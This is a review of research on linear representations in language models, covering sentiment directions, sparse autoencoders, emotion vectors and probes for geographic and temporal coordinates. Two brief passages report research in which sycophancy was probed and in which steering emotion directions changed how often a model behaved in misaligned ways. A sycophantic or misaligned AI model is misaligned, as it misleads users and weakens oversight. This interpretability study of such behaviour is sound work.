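Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) explain linear representations through training. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* describes text as the product of hidden binary concepts and analyses what a model learns when it predicts the next token. At the last layer, the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, makes log-odds a linear function of the activation, as in the formula for "queen" and "king". If a concept shifts the log-odds of many word pairs by a constant amount, moving the activation in a consistent direction is a natural way to produce that shift, and gradient descent, the standard training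 procedure, favours this solution.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) looked at the data instead. They studied facts that link two things, such as a country and its capital, and tested whether a linear map could take the activation for the subject in a middle layer to the activation for the object at the end:

$$h_{\text{object}} = W h_{\text{subject}} + b$$

In the open models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this worked for relations whose two members often appear together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, but failed for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. This is the only account of the three that predicts which concepts will be linear. Lee and colleagues note that the link to frequency is so far a correlation, and that other factors may matter.

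In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue from the architecture that a feature read by a linear operation must occupy the same subspace in every context. Attention heads copy information from the residual stream with a matrix, and another matrix produces the final scores, so both operations are linear. If such an operation reads a feature by computing $w \cdot h$, then all inputs that need the same output must have the same component of $h$ along $w$ and may differ only in directions perpendicular to it. The proof is sound, but it covers only features that a linear operation can already read. It explains why a linearly readable feature keeps the same direction from one sentence to the next, but does less to explain why so many features are linearly readable.

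In their experiment, they trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model's representations of the numbers formed circles, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. The model could therefore develop linear structure, but did not have to when its output was nonlinear.

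None of this explains where linear structure is strongest. The proofs of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues cover only the last layer, but probes for sentiment and political perspective work best in the middle layers. In one 2025 study of six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Most of the nonlinear shapes that Lee and colleagues list come from the last layer, where the theory would suggest linear structure.

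Gupta and colleagues plan their experiments around the reasonable guess that early and middle layers represent the content of the text while late layers prepare the next token. This would explain why representations of the text's properties fade in the late layers, but not why they are linear in the middle layers, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a researcher who probes layer 15 cannot cite the last-layer theorems as support.

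### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe finds a direction for a label that somebody has chosen. Sparse autoencoders look for directions without any labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation $x$ from a large dictionary of vectors while using only a few of them at a time. In the form that Engels and colleagues give, it minimises

$$\sum_x \|x - D\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)\|_0$$

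The columns of $D$ are the dictionary vectors. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the last term counts how many dictionary vectors are active. In practice, researchers replace this count with a smoother penalty because the count is hard to optimise. The best-known feature found with this method is one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic's researchers increased its activation, the model's answers shifted towards the bridge.

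Each unit of a sparse autoencoder computes a weighted sum of the activation and keeps it if it is positive. The unit is therefore a linear probe with a threshold, but its weights are learned by reconstructing activations rather than from labels. Saurez and colleagues report that these units did not consistently outperform simple linear baselines on probing tasks when Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared them, although one might have hoped that learning without labels would give cleaner concepts, and so better detectors, than fitting directions to a particular dataset. An ordinary linear probe is thus the natural place to start for anyone who has a label and some examples. Sparse autoencoders remain useful when nobody knows which labels to try, which was the difficulty with Othello.

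Autoencoders have trouble with the days of the week, which lie on a circle, because each unit, like a single probe, has only one direction. An autoencoder therefore has to cover the circle with many units pointing in similar directions. Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity and examining each group as a whole. They ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by a measure of irreducibility, and the groups for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

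The autoencoder's plane transferred to another layer better than the plane from a trained probe. Both planes came from layer 8 of Mistral 7B, where the probe's plane was slightly better for changing the model's answers to questions about days. When Engels and colleagues used the same planes at layer 6, the probe's plane had almost no effect, while the autoencoder's worked about as well as before. The probe had evidently fitted details of layer 8 that the representation of days did not depend on, and its score at layer 8 did not reflect this.

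## Sentiment as a single direction

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, OpenAI researchers Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a single number inside a language model that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They trained the model, a recurrent network, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It read text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and predicted the next byte from a running summary of 4,096 numbers, called units. When they fitted a logistic regression to this summary, they noticed that one unit corresponded to sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

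The unit also affected what the network wrote. Holding it at +1 produced praise, and holding it at −1 produced complaints, although some complaints included a friendly sentence. Radford and his co-authors suspect this is because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" does not establish why sentiment ended up in one unit. One possible reason is that the gates in its LSTM multiply each unit separately, which may encourage concepts to line up with single units. A transformer's residual stream has no preferred coordinates, so the equivalent there would be a direction spread over many coordinates.

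### Template reviews and five methods

Tigges and colleagues looked for a single sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open transformers. They built their training data from the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", where the adjective and the verb were either both positive or both negative. They used 55 adjectives for training and kept 30 for testing. They fitted every direction to activations at the adjective, so the verbs were also unseen during fitting.

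Two of the five methods are logistic regression and the difference of means. Two others, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), use no labels. K-means sorts the activations into two clusters, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's. PCA takes the direction along which the activations vary most.

The fifth method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns from the model's output. It relies on a narrow form of activation patching. Take two prompts that differ in sentiment, with activations $h$ and $h'$ at the same layer and token, and a direction $\theta$ of length 1. During the run on the first prompt, one replaces $h$ with

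$$h - (h\cdot\theta)\,\theta + (h'\cdot\theta)\,\theta$$

This swaps the score along $\theta$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $\theta$ unchanged. DAS adjusts $\theta$ by gradient descent until the swap moves the model's prediction as far as possible towards the answer for the second prompt.

In the first layer of GPT2-small, the five methods found similar directions. The cosine similarity was 94.6% between PCA and the difference of means, 87.1% between DAS and logistic regression, and 72.6% between DAS and k-means, the least similar pair. No method's direction had a cosine similarity above 2.4% with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues interpret the five directions as noisy estimates of a single one. This is plausible, though the DAS and k-means directions are 43 degrees apart. All five methods also used the same few dozen adjectives, so their agreement shows that these adjectives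 separate along one main axis but is weak evidence about other text.

The evidence from other text is fairly good. The researchers used the directions to score tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and asked GPT-4 to label tokens as positive, neutral or negative in context. Among the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring 0.1% of tokens, the directions gave the right sign for 78% (k-means) to 89% (logistic regression). Most tokens in between were neutral. The researchers checked GPT-4's labels by hand only cursorily.

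A harder test used sentences in which an adverb described how a traveller walked. In GPT2-small, the k-means direction from the adjectives classified these adverbs with 50% accuracy, or chance, before the first layer. Accuracy rose to 84% at layer 6 and fell to 32% at the end of the network. In a Pythia model, a direction fitted to English adjectives gave sensible scores to the opening of *Harry Potter* in French, but only from the middle layers on.

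### Negation across the layers

In GPT2-small, the score at "fail" in "You never fail" starts out negative and becomes positive after a few layers. A list of positive and negative words would get this sentence wrong, because "fail" is a negative word. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples of this kind and compared the score at the negated word after layer 1 and after layer 10. The score switched between negative and positive in 78% of cases along the PCA direction, 96% along the k-means and DAS directions, and all cases along the logistic regression direction.

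The researchers traced part of the mechanism for "I would not hesitate". An attention head in layer 1 attends from "hesitate" to the word just before it when that word is "not", but doesn't when it is "always". This head is one of the main contributors to a neuron in layer 3 that responds to "hesitate" after a negation and writes to the sentiment direction. Another neuron, in layer 6, responds to "but" after "not bad". These are single examples, which they call anecdotal. Still, the change of sign must come from the model's processing of context, because a static embedding could not produce it.

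### Moving the prediction

To test whether the direction affects the output, Tigges and colleagues patched it in Pythia-1.4b. They used held-out template reviews and 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review sentences with human labels. They added a prompt to the Treebank phrases asking for the review's sentiment, and kept only phrases that the model already classified correctly.

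The outcome is a difference in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. In the table, a shift of 0% means patching had no effect, and 100% means the difference moved all the way to its value for the other prompt. A flip means the prediction changed from positive to negative or the reverse.

| Direction | Templates: shift | Templates: flips | Treebank: shift | Treebank: flips |
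|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Each figure comes from the best layer. Every method did far better than a random direction, including the two that used no labels. On the Treebank, the directions worked best near the middle of the network, which is further evidence that they capture more than the sentiment of individual words.

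Counting flipped predictions exaggerates the gap between DAS and logistic regression on the Treebank, because a prediction flips only when the shift passes roughly 50%. The average shift was 47% for DAS and 31% for logistic regression, so many DAS patches passed that threshold and most logistic regression patches did not. The gap in average shift still needs an explanation, since logistic regression was the best of the five methods at classifying tokens.

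The gap is possible because a probe's weight vector may not be the right direction for changing the output. Suppose a negative review gives the activation (−2, −1), a positive one gives (2, 1), and the later layers use only the second coordinate. Replacing the whole negative activation with the positive one raises that coordinate by 2. A probe along (1, 0) classifies every review correctly, because the sign of the first coordinate always matches the sentiment. But patching along (1, 0) changes only the first coordinate, so the output stays the same.

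DAS would find a different direction, (0.8, 0.6). The scores of the two reviews along it are −2.2 and 2.2, so the patch adds 4.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (3.52, 2.64). The second coordinate rises by 2.64, which is 132% of what a complete replacement achieves. This is how a shift can exceed 100%, as the 109.8% in the table does. The patched activation is (1.52, 1.64), a combination that neither review produces. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit to a dataset and may push activations outside their normal range, so they kept the simpler methods as a check. The 17% from logistic regression is thus the more conservative figure, while the 53.5% is closer to an estimate of how much effect a single well-chosen direction can have.

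The share of Treebank flips fell to 49.0% with two DAS dimensions and to 39.4% with three. The extra dimensions evidently fitted peculiarities of the templates. This is some evidence for a single direction, but the templates contain only blunt praise and condemnation, so DAS was unlikely to learn a second kind of sentiment from them.

In GPT2-small, the researchers identified nine attention heads that are mainly responsible for the model's predictions on the template reviews. Patching this circuit's full activations at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of predictions, while patching only the component along the sentiment direction flipped 58.3%. They also steered the same model by adding negative multiples of the direction while it continued an enthusiastic review. The continuations became gradually more hostile as the multiple grew, but stayed reasonably coherent.

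### Sentiment on commas and names

GPT2-small predicts the last word of the template reviews partly by attending directly from the end of the prompt to the adjective and the verb. Two heads in layer 7 also copy sentiment from those words to the second "movie", and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call it summarization when the model collects information on a token that has no sentiment of its own and uses it later.

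"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" studied how Pythia-2.8b processes sentiment in short stories about two people. In a typical story, Carl hates parties and avoids them, Jack loves parties and joins them, both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text ends with "Jack feels very". The model should prefer "excited" to "nervous" as the next word. The attention heads important for this task attended mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties" and wrote to the second "Jack" and to "feels". Other heads then read from these two tokens to produce the answer.

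The researchers measured how much the commas matter by replacing activations with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They froze the attention patterns so that the model couldn't attend to other tokens instead. Replacing the activations for the whole phrase, including the comma, lowered the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only those for the words before the comma lowered it by 38%, and replacing only those for the comma lowered it by 37%, so the comma mattered about as much as the words it summarises.

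Inserting irrelevant text after each preference, such as details about a red hat, increased the effect of the full stops relative to that of the phrases. The ratio rose from 0.29 with no inserted tokens to 0.63 with 10, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

The best-known figures come from ordinary film reviews. Tigges and colleagues took Treebank sentences that contain a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the component along the DAS sentiment direction at every token and every layer, and accuracy fell to 62%. With two possible answers, chance is 50%, so the model had 50 points to lose and lost 38 of them:

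$$\frac{100-62}{100-50}=\frac{38}{50}=76\%$$

Removing the same component at the commas alone caused a loss of 18 points out of 50 (36%), which is nearly half (47%) of the 38-point loss. Removing random directions at all tokens changed the results by less than 1%, so the loss is not just a side effect of disturbing the model.

The share of the effect due to commas is about half when measured by accuracy but a quarter when measured by logit difference, which fell by 71% with the direction ablated everywhere and by 18% with it ablated only at the commas. Replacing each comma's entire activation with the average comma activation lowered accuracy by 19 points, compared with 18 points for ablating only the sentiment direction there. So nearly everything on the commas that mattered for this task lay along the sentiment direction. This is less true across the whole text, because the model was still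 12 points above chance after the direction was ablated everywhere.

Later evidence suggests that models differ in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on small logic puzzles, then set activations to zero to test whether full stops and question marks were necessary (accuracy collapses without them) and sufficient (accuracy holds with nothing else). They were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, in one of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model and in no layer of Gemma, an open model from Google. The GPT-2 result is less striking because the effect in the late layers came mostly from the question mark, which ends the puzzle, so information has to arrive there anyway. The experiments did not test sentiment directly, but they are a reason not to assume that current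 models store sentiment on commas as Pythia does.

### Layers, pooling and model size

If sentiment starts on the words and moves to later tokens, the best layer for a probe should depend on which tokens it reads. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*. They compared twelve classifiers and six ways of combining tokens on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, using three sets of film reviews and a set of short texts labelled as joy, sadness, anger, fear, love or surprise. The table gives accuracy on one of the film review sets, SST-2 (taken from the Stanford Treebank), and on the emotion texts.

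| Model | SST-2, last token | SST-2, best pooling | Emotions, last token | Emotions, best pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 93.5% | 94.5% | 68.3% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3B | 95.2% | 95.9% | 69.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama 8B | 95.3% | 96.1% | 68.9% | 86.9% |

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive and negative sentiment is easiest to detect in the middle layers and emotions in the early ones. The middle layers were best for sentiment when probes used only the last token of a review. But when probes combined the mean, maximum and minimum over all tokens, one at layer 3 of the 8B model did as well as one at layer 14. In the early layers the information is still spread over the words, and pooling can collect it before attention heads move it to the last token.

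The best emotion probe for the 8B model read layer 0, where the model has processed little or no context. It scored 18 points higher than the best probe on the last token. Much of its success probably comes from recognising words that go with each emotion, so its score reflects vocabulary more than how the model represents feelings.

They also conclude that representations improve with model size. At the last token, there was no clear improvement for emotions and only a small one for film reviews. The large gains came with pooling, where a bigger model also gives the probe more numbers as input. Accuracy rose more steeply with size when the models were asked directly. Without examples in the prompt, the 1B model classified 72.1% of SST-2 correctly and the 8B model 93.4%. Even the smallest model therefore has most of the information, and increasing size mainly improves the ability to answer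 the question.

Linear classifiers predicted sentiment about as well as more flexible ones. On SST-2, logistic regression was the best of the twelve classifiers for the 8B model. These results support the claim that sentiment can be decoded linearly, but they do not yet show that the model represents it along a single direction.

### One direction or several

A positive–negative axis might in fact be two directions, one for positive sentiment and one for negative. Tigges and colleagues argue that this distinction is not well defined. They found another direction that separates emotionally loaded words from neutral ones, and called it valence. If $x$ is the valence direction and $y$ is the sentiment direction, one can define a positive direction $p$ and a negative direction $n$:

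$$p = x + y, \qquad n = x - y$$

If we start from $p$ and $n$ instead, we can recover $x = (p+n)/2$ and $y = (p-n)/2$. Both pairs span the same plane, and no measurement of the activations alone can show which pair is the real one.

Researchers can measure whether both dimensions of the plane matter. A review that praises the acting and pans the script might score near zero for sentiment, as might a sentence about a bus timetable, but the two differ in valence because only the review is emotionally loaded. Training a probe only on clearly positive and clearly negative examples gives it no signal about this second dimension, since both classes are equally loaded.

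Tigges and colleagues also caution that the direction they found might be an average over more specific kinds of sentiment, much as the first principal component summarises several related variables. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* by varying how a text expresses sentiment. They had GPT-4o write about a good and a bad outcome for each of 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation. It wrote eight versions of each outcome, four in different tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and four for different audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), which gave 3,536 texts.

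For every event and style they subtracted the activation for the bad outcome from the activation for the good one. The average of these differences over 155 training events gave a shared sentiment direction. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average difference for new events had a cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975 with the shared direction, depending on the model and the pooling. For single pairs of texts, however, the direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. After removing it, 83% to 91% of the length remained. (Squared lengths add up, so a direction with 30% of the squared length leaves √0.70, or about 84%, of the length.)

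Averaging explains how both results can be true. Suppose the shared direction accounts for 0.25 of each pair's squared length, and the other 0.75 is unrelated from one event to the next. Averaging over the 33 test events divides the unrelated part's squared length by 33, leaving 0.023. The average then has a cosine similarity of √(0.25/0.273) ≈ 0.96 with the shared direction. We would therefore expect a figure around 0.96 if the direction were present in every comparison but made up only a modest part of each.

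The size of the remainder does not show that sentiment itself has many dimensions, because a text about a restaurant that kept its guests informed and one about a restaurant that confused them also report different facts in different words. Du and colleagues therefore tested whether the remainder depended on style. They compared each new remainder with the average remainder for each tone and picked the tone with the closest average. This identified the correct tone 11 to 36 percentage points more often than with shuffled labels, and the correct audience 5 to 33 points more often.

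They then removed a three-dimensional subspace for tone or audience from the remainders. Their measures of the targeted style fell to between 46% and 64% of their original level, while removing random subspaces of the same size made no difference. Because this test changes only stored activations, it doesn't show that the model uses the style information. The most likely interpretation is that the step from bad to good differs somewhat between formal and casual texts. Part of this difference may be vocabulary, because formal and casual complaints use different words.

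To test output, the researchers steered Llama towards a target tone along a direction perpendicular to shared sentiment. GPT-4o chose the steered text for tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons, and 150 of 152 steered texts kept the requested good or bad outcome. This is strong evidence that tone can change without sentiment changing. It bears less on whether tone alters the representation of sentiment, because the researchers computed the steering direction by averaging over good and bad outcomes, which cancels the interaction between tone and sentiment.

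### From sentiment to emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for finer distinctions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), they found directions for 171 human emotion concepts, each derived from stories the model had written about that emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that related emotions had similar directions, and that the set's main axes were close to valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how calm or agitated it is). Valence corresponds to the sentiment direction in the work on GPT-2 and Pythia. These findings fit the suspicion that a sentiment direction summarises several more specific ones.

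The model also represented the speaker's emotion separately from that of the other participant in a conversation. A single score for the tone of a text would mix the two. Steering along the emotion directions changed the model's preferences and how often it behaved in misaligned ways. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion, and make no claim about subjective experience.

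Researchers disagree about whether the directions represent emotions. A story about desperation usually describes a desperate situation, such as a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* proposes that the directions track such situations, which people happen to describe in emotional terms, and points out that 171 emotion probes cannot detect anything perpendicular to all 171 of their directions. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that averaged static word vectors reproduce much of the decoding results, which makes those results weaker evidence than they seem. The steering results fit both interpretations, because a model that represents desperate situations would also act differently if someone strengthened that representation.

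## Places and dates as coordinates

Places and dates are cleaner targets for a probe than sentiment or emotion, because a city's latitude and a novel's year of publication are on record, while readers can disagree about the tone of a review. They are also numbers on a scale, so a probe has to get distances right as well as order. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded from the success of such probes that language models represent space and time. Their probes recover a recognisable map of the world, but a probe could produce much the same map from a model that represents only which country each place is in.

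### Six lists of names

Gurnee and Tegmark assembled three lists of places and three lists of people, works and events with known dates. They probed three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives held-out R² for Llama-2-70B at 60% of the network's depth, where scores have levelled off. The nonlinear probe is a small network with 256 hidden neurons.

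| Dataset | Names | Label | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.885 | 0.884 |
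| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The world list contains cities, lakes and buildings whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. The historical figures died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, and the headlines date from 2010 to 2020. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The researchers rewrote these in the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probed token would not be a state name. Attention heads can still carry "Iowa" forward to that token, so for these places the probe may be reading the location from the prompt.

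The nonlinear probe improved on the linear one by at most 0.02 in all three Llama-2 models, but this may not hold for other models. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, probed two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, and found that nonlinear probes consistently located cities better than linear ones. They also averaged activations over the whole prompt, so the different result could come from the models or from the averaging.

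Larger models scored higher, with the biggest gains on the more obscure material. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-70B, R² rose from 0.881 to 0.911 for world places, from 0.219 to 0.359 for New York, and from 0.564 to 0.746 for headlines. The Pythia models did much worse than the Llama models, which Gurnee and Tegmark suspect is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama on 2 trillion. *World Properties without World Models* later closely reproduced the Llama-2-7B results, with an R² of 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

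The researchers also varied the text before the name. Adding "What is the latitude and longitude of" or a hint that the place was in New York made little or no difference to the probe's scores, so the model computes the location whether or not the prompt asks for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores more than the researchers expected, and writing the name in capitals had a smaller effect. A probe trained on bare names may therefore do worse on names inside a real document.

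### A map made of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark point out themselves that a good latitude probe does not require a model that represents latitude. Suppose the activation for a city contains a vector of length 1 for its country, perpendicular to the vectors for all other countries, and nothing else about its location. With two cities from each of four countries, the best probe is

$$w = 65\,e_{\text{Norway}} + 41.5\,e_{\text{Italy}} - 2.5\,e_{\text{Kenya}} - 35.5\,e_{\text{Chile}}$$

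where $e_{\text{Norway}}$ is the vector for Norway, and each coefficient is the mean latitude of that country's two cities. The activation for Oslo contains $e_{\text{Norway}}$ and none of the other three, so its score is 65.

| City | Latitude | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Tromsø | 70 | 65 | −5 |
| Milan | 45 | 41.5 | −3.5 |
| Palermo | 38 | 41.5 | 3.5 |
| Nairobi | −1 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
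| Mombasa | −4 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Arica | −18 | −35.5 | −17.5 |
| Punta Arenas | −53 | −35.5 | 17.5 |

The R² is 0.95, higher than any score in the Llama-2 table, although nothing in these activations encodes that Norway is north of Italy. The probe learned all the geography from its labels, and it is contained in the four coefficients. The remaining error is entirely within countries. For example, the probe gives Arica and Punta Arenas the same latitude, although they are at opposite ends of Chile, about 3,900 km apart.

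The real data are much like the example. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz predicted the coordinates of each of the world places from the mean coordinates of its country, with an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting year of death from the century alone gave an R² of 1.00 to two decimals, because the list spans almost 3,000 years. Llama-2-7B's probe had a median error of 95 years when predicting year of death. Its probe for places ordered them poorly within countries, and R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude when Barenholtz replaced each prediction with the average prediction for that country.

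A probe could therefore reach an R² of 0.911 for the whole world even if the model has no map. The US list has the same problem, with states in place of countries.

### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

The two possibilities lead to different results when the probe is tested on a country missing from its training data. In the example, if Oslo and Tromsø are left out, the Norway vector is absent from the training data, so the ridge penalty leaves the probe's weight on that vector at zero. The probe then predicts its constant term for both cities, which is about 1 degree north, the average of the other six cities. If the model represented latitude itself, the direction learned from Italy, Kenya and Chile would also work for Norway.

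Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time from the world list, and did the same with states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years on the other lists. They measured proximity error, which for Oslo, for example, is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Oslo than Oslo's own predicted position is. A perfect probe scores 0, and random predictions score 0.5. In a second test, they left out whole types of entity, such as all the books. The table gives the results for Llama-2-70B.

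| Dataset | Block left out | Error, block included | Error, block left out | Error, type included | Error, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films, books | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
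| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

For world places the error more than doubled but stayed far below chance, so the model must represent more than a set of unrelated countries. The probe tended to place a held-out country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the probe reads features the model has learned but memorises how to convert them into degrees. They also say that a hierarchy of memberships would explain the result. If the model also had a vector for the Nordic countries, a probe trained on places in Sweden would put Oslo somewhere near Stockholm. In New York, leaving out a borough brought the error close to chance, which suggests that the model represents little geography there that carries over between boroughs.

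The results for historical figures look much better, with the error rising only from 0.115 to 0.119. However, leaving out a century is an easier test than leaving out a country, because almost every century has a neighbour on each side. Someone who died in 1450 has much in common with people who died in 1390 and 1510, and the probe was trained on both groups.

Barenholtz left larger blocks out of the probes' training data. When each of five continents was left out in turn, probes on Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B did worse than always guessing the mean coordinates. Leaving out a fifth of the historical figures at a time, all from one stretch of years, lowered R² for Llama-2-7B from 0.78 to 0.19. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar limit in commercial models that turn a text into a single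 vector. They defined a time axis by subtracting the vectors of early news days from those of late ones. The axis ordered the days in between well but failed for days before or after them. All these probes work much better between known examples than beyond them.

The test with entity types checks whether a model has one latitude direction for cities and a different one for lakes. Errors rose only moderately, except for songs, films and books. The predicted order was still good for those three types, so the error was mostly a constant shift, which arose because the types are spread differently over time. The test cannot rule out that the probe relies on country membership, since Norwegian lakes and Norwegian cities would share the same vector for Norway.

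A full probe on Llama-2-70B has 8,192 weights per coordinate, enough to memorise a lot. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also trained probes on only the few directions along which the activations vary most. As they added directions, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². They conclude that space and time are among the dozen or so most prominent directions, and that the other weights mainly convert the model's units into degrees and years. But country membership would be prominent too, since it alone accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations for places in Barenholtz's analysis.

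Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model has reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and regions, and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. This would explain why probes interpolate well and extrapolate badly, but nobody has yet extracted such reference points from a language model.

### The date line

Suva, the capital of Fiji, and Apia, the capital of Samoa, are less than 1,200 km apart, but their longitudes are 178 and −172 degrees, a difference of 350. A regression on longitude therefore penalizes a prediction of 178 for Apia almost as much as the worst possible error. Squared error also doesn't adjust for the length of a degree of longitude, which at 60 degrees north is half what it is at the equator.

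One can avoid both problems by using a point on a sphere as the target. With latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$, the point is

$$u = (\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\varphi)$$

*CartoVec* (2026), a system that turns coordinates into embeddings, uses this formula for its input. Suva becomes (−0.95, 0.03, −0.31) and Apia becomes (−0.96, −0.14, −0.24). These points are 0.18 Earth radii apart, or about 1,160 km, which is correct. A linear probe can predict the three numbers separately, but, as with the days of the week, turning them back into a longitude takes a nonlinear step.

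Chen and colleagues kept latitude and longitude as the probe's outputs and changed the training loss instead. They replaced squared error with the distance over the Earth's surface, where $r$ is its radius:

$$d = 2r\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\Delta\varphi}{2}+\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\,\sin^2\frac{\Delta\lambda}{2}}$$

Under this loss, a prediction of 188 for Apia is correct, because 188 and −172 are the same meridian. On the map produced by probing GPT-Neo, China and Japan merged under squared error but were separate under the new loss. A single linear score for longitude still has to break the circle somewhere, so the new loss reduces the problem at the date line but does not remove it.

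Feuerstein and colleagues looked for signs that a model represents longitude as a loop. They divided the world's well-known populated places into three stretches, starting at Manhattan, Budapest and Tokyo, and ordered each stretch along its own axis in one of Google's embedding models. The correlations with the true order were 0.79, 0.70 and 0.93. The highest was for the stretch from Tokyo to Manhattan, which crosses the date line, where a single straight axis from −180 to 180 would have failed. But the texts included the country's name, as in "Manhattan, United States", so a rough ordering of countries could explain much of the result.

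Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees at the date line, but few of the places in these datasets lie near it, so the jump probably lowers the published probes' scores only slightly. It matters more for interpreting a low score, because a linear probe could predict longitude badly even if the model represented the globe perfectly.

### Time neurons and edited cities

Gurnee and Tegmark searched the MLP blocks of the Llama-2 models for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found individual neurons that track location or date across every type of entity in a dataset. These neurons are better evidence of what the model uses than the probes are, because the model learned their weights without coordinates or dates as labels.

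Gurnee and Tegmark intervened on neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, whose activation has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The prompt named a famous work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They fixed the neuron's activation at one value for every token in the prompt, then repeated this over a range of values. Changing the value changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried, a song, a film and a book. The neuron can therefore influence the dates the model predicts, though three works are too few to show how often it does.

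The researchers also set neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. Zeroing one space neuron in layer 20 cut the probability of "Europe" to about a seventh of its original value after a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in the region. Zeroing another space neuron most worsened predictions of towns' climate class. Climate depends heavily on latitude, so this neuron may respond to climate and track latitude only as a consequence.

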